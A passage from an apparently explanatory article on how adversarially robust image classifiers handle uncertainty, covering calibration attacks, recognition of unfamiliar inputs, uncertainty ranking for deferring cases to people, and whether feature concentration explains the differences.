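Robust networks can still give misleading confidence. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports attacks that severely damage calibration without changing accuracy, even in classifiers trained to resist attacks on their accuracy. Robust networks can also fail to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Ledda and colleagues tested six robust CIFAR-10 networks on MNIST digits, which belong to none of their classes. The probability that a digit got a higher entropy than an ordinary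 image ranged from 60% to 94%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

For a system that passes its doubtful cases to a person, the ranking of predictions by uncertainty matters more than calibration. If 10 of 100 predictions are wrong, a perfect ranking marks those 10 as the most uncertain. Rescaling the scores can often correct underconfidence, which need not affect the ranking, but it cannot repair a bad ranking. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt compared adversarial training methods under common conditions. Several methods raised accuracy under attack but made the ranking worse, so a system could make fewer mistakes but pass a smaller share of them to a person.

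Sournac and colleagues propose training the uncertainty directly. The network gives each class a positive number and divides it by the total to get that class's probability. The numbers (8, 1, 1) and (80, 10, 10) give the same probabilities, but the larger total represents more evidence. Training penalises changes that an attack causes in the logarithms of these numbers. If no logarithm changes by more than 0.1, no class probability can change by more than a factor of about 1.22. Sournac and colleagues report a better combination of robustness and uncertainty ranking than earlier methods.

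### Is concentration responsible?

None of these studies shows that feature concentration causes the differences in uncertainty, because none varied concentration while holding robustness fixed. The formula for the best robust prediction does not include input features, so it predicts underconfidence regardless of how many pixels a network responds to.

Concentration by itself can raise the flip probability, because independent errors change the score more when the same total sensitivity is spread over fewer features.

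Chen and colleagues' gradient distillation experiment suggests that this happens in practice. On ImageNet-100, the distilled network was less concentrated than the ordinary robust one, and Gaussian noise apparently flipped fewer of its correct answers. Testing the same two networks would show whether concentration also affects calibration and uncertainty ranking.
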